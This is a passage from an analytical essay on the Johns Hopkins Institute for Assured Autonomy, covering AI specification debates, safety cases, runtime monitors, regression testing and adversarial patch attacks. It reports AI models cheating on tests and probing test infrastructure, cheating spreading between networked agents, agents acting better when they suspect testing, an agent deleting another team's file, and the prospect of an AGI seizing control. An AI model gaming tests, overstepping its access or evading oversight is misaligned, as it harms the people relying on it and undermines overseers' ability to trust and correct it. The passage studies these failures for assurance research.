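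The first premise is true of the components Byrnes has in mind, such as a sensor that must report a measurement every few milliseconds within a stated error. He supports the third with the example of Jeff Bezos. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one could have given him a specification for a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist. I think an assurance engineer should dispute the second premise. It describes what companies will want to build, but a government or a cautious developer could settle for narrower systems that people can specify. Byrnes would answer that the economic incentive to build the other kind is enormous.

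A common objection is that a specification needs to list only what the system must not do. For example, nobody told Bezos how to build Amazon, but the law limited what he could do. One reader of the post made a similar point from industrial safety, where engineers identify unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them, without prescribing every action.

Byrnes replies that a clever system that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system obeys their spirit, the long list is unnecessary, because "Don't do bad things" would work as well. In either case, nobody yet knows how to make the system obey reliably.

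An experiment on current models provides evidence for both sides. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, a large improvement from a few sentences of text. But eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, much as the loophole argument would predict.

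The other half of the dilemma seems too hasty. A long document can teach the spirit of a rule through examples, as decided cases do in law, and another reader noted that AI companies already write such large specifications for their chatbots. The real disagreement is over whether the lesson would hold for a far more capable system in unfamiliar conditions. Byrnes compares current successes to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may be useless at speed in cold rain.

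A third reader suggested using redundancy, as engineers do. If three independent checkers each miss one fault in a thousand, all three will miss the same fault only once in a billion. But copies of one model may not be independent, because they may share the same weakness. They may also influence one another. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

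Byrnes calls the practices of high-reliability engineering "the bare minimum" for making the task very difficult instead of hopeless. The solar probe's builders could test for heat and radiation, but their instrument had to work the first time it entered the corona. Byrnes expects that AGI would also have to work the first time, since a powerful system's first chance to seize control might leave developers no second attempt. He wants both deep understanding and careful tests, and supposes that the specification would have to describe the system's motives or disposition, but he admits that he doesn't know how to write such a specification.

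### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases are probably the best meeting place for assurance and alignment, because they require someone to state a claim and defend each step of the argument for it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers might build a safety case around an AI model. They want good reasons to believe that a harm will occur very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands.

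They distinguish two approaches. One, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek confidence in the model itself through training, testing and internal safeguards. The other, the dependability perspective, is to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors. They prefer the second because strong confidence in a component requires understanding how it works, which they consider infeasible for current AI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report by researchers from many American universities, likewise finds that today's complex models are opaque and come with no safety guarantees on their predictions.

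The agent that deleted another team's file can illustrate the choice. Suppose a company claims that this agent, when managing the company's shared storage, will destroy another team's data no more than once in a million tasks.

The company might first offer test results. If the agent completes 300 realistic tasks without destroying anyone's data, the company can be 95% confident that the agent would do so in less than about 1% of such tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, as it would for self-driving cars. Even then, the weakest step would be inferring from the tests how the agent will behave in real use. That inference assumes that the agent doesn't behave better when it suspects it is being tested, and that its colleagues in the real job won't teach it bad habits.

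Alternatively, the company could put an ordinary access-control program between the agent and the storage to refuse any request to delete another team's file. The argument would then depend very little on the agent, and engineers could verify the program by conventional means. Runtime assurance for vehicles uses the same idea. The weakest step in the argument would now be the program, which works only if the ownership records are right and the agent has no other route to the files.

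This works well because simple software can easily check file ownership. A guard meant to ensure that the agent never gives a customer misleading advice would have to interpret the advice, and so would probably need an AI model of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where the guard needs AI to perceive the road. They propose layers of different, progressively simpler guards, and accept that many systems will require some confidence in the AI itself. Alignment research would have to supply much of that confidence.

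Their approach is also limited for extreme risks. Engineers can often tolerate some failures if people can recover and learn from them, but not when the harm is irreversible. For such risks, Bloomfield and Rushby would use the same techniques to detect near misses early, before a system reaches a critical stage of development or deployment.

Researchers at York take a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their argument applies to both narrow systems and frontier models, and covers ethical matters such as privacy and fairness as well as physical safety. This scope is close to the Johns Hopkins institute's broad idea of assurance, and it raises the same question of who should judge the evidence on fairness.

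The institute has no evident part in this work on frontier safety cases. According to Johns Hopkins APL, it leads Johns Hopkins' involvement in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but that does not show that it helped develop the method. Its parent laboratory, APL, has a slightly closer link, because it is the evaluator in DARPA's ANSR programme, which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their report to support. In the institute's own draft, the chapter on process assurance and certification, which might have covered safety cases, is one of the empty headings.

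## What the institute has produced and whom it has influenced

Johns Hopkins has put money, staff and much organising effort into the institute. The resulting research includes some useful early-stage methods. There is much less public evidence that regulators, companies or other researchers have changed what they do because of it.

### The first ten projects

In early 2020 the institute began ten two-year projects with $6.5 million, a little over a fifth of the university's $30 million commitment. It chose them from proposals across the university, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*. Twenty-one researchers led the work, and every project paired someone from the engineering school with someone from APL.

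LaPointe and colleagues place five of the projects under the technology pillar. These covered explanations of what deep learning systems do, comparison of software versions, verification of learned controllers for uncrewed vehicles, defences against doctored images, and learning methods that account for risk. The ecosystem pillar had two, on AI-controlled infrastructure and on traffic management for drones flying below 400 feet.

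The other three projects came under policy and governance. One combined traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with opinion surveys to develop policy for self-driving cars. Another worked on fairness and privacy, for example by generating medical images to improve diagnosis for underrepresented groups. The third, which doesn't fit the policy category well, taught robots to respect social boundaries in offices and hospitals. One of that project's leaders was I-Jeng Wang, who co-wrote the institute's unfinished report on AI safety, but none of the ten projects dealt with systems that deceive their operators or resist correction.

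### A monitor for traffic lights

RADICS (Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems) applies runtime assurance to city infrastructure. In *RADICS*, a 2021 workshop paper, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues tested it on traffic lights in a simulated two-by-two street grid.

The trusted backup was a fixed timer, set so that a car would wait at most once at each junction. The AI controller learned by trial and error for about a week, with 500 cars an hour arriving on each road. In that traffic it did about 10% better than the timer.

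Two monitors watched the AI. The first measured the average speed of all the cars. The second ran a simulation every ten seconds to predict the average speed over the next 100 seconds, assuming that cars kept arriving at the recent rate. The timer took over if either figure fell below 4 metres per second. The AI got control back only after 60 seconds had passed and both figures were above 5.

The researchers then cut the traffic on seven of the eight roads to 100 cars an hour for five minutes, which reduced the total from 4,000 cars an hour to 1,200. The AI had not trained on this pattern and handled it badly, even though the lighter traffic should have made the job easier. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

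| Controller | Usual traffic | Unusual traffic | Usual traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| AI alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with speed monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| RADICS (both monitors) | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

Over the whole run, RADICS was about 5% faster than the timer, while the AI alone was 2% slower. The second monitor mattered because, with only the first, the system kept returning control to the AI as soon as the timer had cleared the traffic, and the AI then failed again. During the unusual traffic, RADICS was still 14% slower than the timer because it had to detect the problem before switching, so it is faster overall only if such episodes are fairly uncommon.

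Wheatman and colleagues call the case study rudimentary and the evaluation preliminary. They chose an anomaly they already knew the AI handled badly, and they tested RADICS only in simulation. The second monitor's task was probably easier than it would be on real streets, because it used one simulation to predict another.

The method also works only if a safe, or at least acceptable, alternative controller exists and no single decision can cause total failure. The researchers think the second condition probably rules out self-driving cars. It would also rule out an AI agent that can permanently delete another team's files with one command.

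### Finding what an update broke

In *Identifying Performance Regression Conditions for Testing & Evaluation of Autonomous Systems*, Stankiewicz and Kobilarov (2021) developed a way to automatically find the conditions in which a new version of a system performs worse than the previous one. Software engineers call this loss of performance a "regression". For example, an update to a ship's navigation software might improve its average test score but make it worse at avoiding a vessel approaching from the right.

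Each test scenario is a list of settings, such as the other vessel's speed and angle of approach, and each run produces a score. The two versions may have gone through different scenarios, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The method therefore fits a statistical model to each version's results and uses it to estimate how that version would have done in the other's scenarios. If $F_A(x)$ is the old version's score in scenario $x$, and $\hat{F}_B(x)$ is the new version's estimated score there, the estimated change is:

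$$\Delta \hat{y}(x) = \hat{F}_B(x) - F_A(x)$$

For example, if the old version scored 0.9 in a head-on approach and the model predicts 0.6 for the new one, the drop of 0.3 suggests a regression. The method then groups such scenarios by how severe the loss is and how similar their settings are, giving more weight to the settings that affect the result most. The engineer gets a short list of conditions to investigate instead of thousands of separate scores.

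The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. Their preferred model gave a 95% range for each estimate, and typically only about 1% to 2% of cases fell outside it, so the ranges were somewhat wider than necessary. Errors grew when there were more settings or fewer test runs. The researchers then applied the method, again in simulation, to an uncrewed surface vessel that had to avoid other vessels under the international collision rules.

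This method is a practical tool for a common problem. When Berkeley researchers retrained Boeing's experimental taxiing network with extra images of the runway crossing, it performed better there but worse elsewhere. The method could help map such trade-offs, but it searches only the settings that testers choose to vary. If they had not varied the time of day, it could not have linked the taxiing network's failures to afternoon shadows.

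### Patches that fool image recognition

The project on image recognition studied what happens when part of a picture is covered, whether by accident or by an attacker. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges a grant from the institute and two from the National Science Foundation. The attack it describes needs no access to the inner workings of the recognition software, only the ability to submit images and read the scores that come back.

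The researchers built a library of 30 textures for each of 1,000 kinds of object. A learning program then picks a texture, cuts a piece from it, and pastes the piece somewhere on the target image. It submits the result to the software and uses the scores to choose a better piece or position, repeating this until the software gets the image wrong or the program reaches its limit.

On 1,000 test images, the attack cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, from 72.8% to 0.3%. The patches covered 3.1% of the image on average and the attack needed about 980 queries, while an earlier method covered 18% of the image and used 10,000 queries. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong answer was harder, but one version of the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with patches covering about a tenth of the image.

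The attack also reduced the accuracy of a network protected by a leading defence from 61.6% to less than 2%. That defence was designed for subtler changes spread over a whole image. A network trained to rely on shape resisted the texture attack no better than an ordinary one, although the researchers had expected it to.

Three of the same researchers also worked on a defence. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested networks that recognise an object from its parts and ignore regions where something seems to block it. On a set of object photographs, a single-patch attack succeeded against 91.6% of the images that a standard network had classified correctly. Training that network on doctored images reduced the attack's success rate to 34.2%. Using the parts-based network instead reduced it to 7.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. With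 eight patches, however, the attack succeeded against the parts-based network 49.2% of the time.

The defence had more trouble with German traffic signs. Speed limit signs differ only in their digits, and the parts-based network identified 61.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the standard network. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy through further training and by combining the two kinds of network, but the attack then succeeded 64.4% of the time. This remained a serious limitation because a car needs both accuracy and resistance to attack. The paper names no funder, and the only evidence connecting it to the institute's project is that they share researchers and a subject.

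The project's title referred to the "physical domain", but both papers used digitally edited images. A sticker on a real stop sign also has to work at different distances and viewing angles, in rain, and when the camera is moving. Philippe Burlina, one of the project's leaders, worked on the physical problem with an APL team. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes that team's method for evaluating patch attacks and the factors that affect their success.

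### Challenge Grants and a scholarship

The institute later funded other teams through Challenge Grants. Ariel Greenberg and Chien-Ming Huang led a team that studied what would enable artificial agents to act with "prosocial intent", according to posts by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (2025). The team examined how to design policies for ethical intervention, including how a partly autonomous machine could recognise a situation it isn't equipped to handle.

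A hospital robot delivering linen might pass a patient lying on the floor. Its written task does not cover patients, but most people would want it to stop and call a nurse. If it also raises the alarm for every visitor who sits down to tie a shoelace, the staff will soon switch the feature off.

This is probably the institute's work that comes closest to alignment, because the robot has to act on what people would want beyond its instructions. Alignment researchers also worry about the risk this creates, that a machine allowed to intervene may do so when its judgement is wrong. The posts describe the question but give no experimental results.

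A National Science Foundation grant that began in May 2022 adds assured autonomy to the university's master's degree in security informatics, according to HigherGov's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)*. The foundation has since raised the grant from about $1.5 million to $3.35 million and extended it to April 2028. Students take seminars and courses and do research projects on using AI for security and on securing AI.

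The grant describes assured autonomy as a merger of cybersecurity and AI, which is much narrower than the institute's four qualities. But the grant gives the institute a plausible route to influence, because graduates must work in cybersecurity for a federal, state, local or tribal government organisation for as long as they held the scholarship. The grant record doesn't show how many students have graduated or where they went.

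### Conferences and the federal consortium

The International Conference on Assured Autonomy grew out of an internal Johns Hopkins event in 2019. The institute launched it with APL and the engineering association IEEE and held the first conference online in March 2022, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The second took place at APL in June 2023, with a chair from Vanderbilt University, according to IEEE's *ICAA 2023*. Vanderbilt hosted the third in Nashville in October 2024. It is unclear whether the series continued after that.

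The 2024 ICAA call for papers listed alignment and the safety of foundation models as topics, which the 2023 call did not. The papers were closer to conventional assurance. IEEE's *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA 2024)* (2024) contains nine full papers and nine shorter reports of work in progress, on subjects such as drone search and rescue, cyber-defence and attacks on machinery. None has "alignment" in its title. Thirteen of the 18 had no Johns Hopkins author, so by then the conference was publishing more than its founders' own work.

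Yair Amir and Tamim Sookoor, who had led RADICS, helped write one of the shorter reports, on AI systems that adjust electricity demand. They were therefore still working on AI control of infrastructure after the first grants ended.

In 2024 the institute also began leading the university's work in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that the Commerce Department set up to develop AI safety standards and practices. NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the consortium, listed Johns Hopkins University among the first members, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and alignment organisations such as Redwood Research. Membership is weak evidence of influence, though, because the list also includes organisations that don't specialise in AI, such as BP, Visa and the New York Public Library.

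Johns Hopkins APL announced plans to collaborate on research, share good practice and help develop testing frameworks. There is no clear public record of what the institute contributed after that. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the parent body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title.

### Recent activity

In October 2025 the institute's graduate students gave five-minute talks on AI and assurance, and its November seminars included one on making decisions under distribution shift. That month it publicised Tinoosh Mohsenin's work on small robot dogs that could search collapsed buildings without relying on external power or the internet. In December, Bellingham helped open a workshop on humans and robots in space, according to the programme for Johns Hopkins University's *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*.

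Evidence from 2026 is sparser. Bellingham was still executive director in March, and the scholarship grant was still running when HigherGov updated its record in July. These facts show that the institute and its teaching continued, but give little information about new research.

### Use by others

The clearest outside use of the institute's work is in research on attacks. *Back in Black* (2021) compares recent attacks that work without access to a model's internals, and includes PatchAttack. Cosgrove and colleagues also used PatchAttack to test their defence. Published attacks are useful even if nobody builds them into a product, because later researchers can test defences against them.

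The institute also appears to have influenced work inside Johns Hopkins. Johns Hopkins APL's *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence* says the laboratory's researchers on AI for national security collaborate closely with experts from the institute. This could bring the institute's methods into defence systems, but the page names no system that uses them.

The institute's project descriptions and 2025 posts likewise name no regulator, frontier AI company or alignment group that has adopted its tools. Some may have done so without it being public, since companies don't usually publish the origins of their internal tests and some of APL's work is classified.

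The institute's influence is perhaps most likely to be found in drone rules. Its 2020 airspace project, led by Lanier Watkins and Louis Whitcomb, was meant to produce simulation tools and recommendations for policy and safety standards. In February 2026 a newsletter from Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reported that one of the laboratory's teams had helped set new standards for drones sharing American airspace. The item doesn't mention the institute, so any link between that team's work and the airspace project is unconfirmed.
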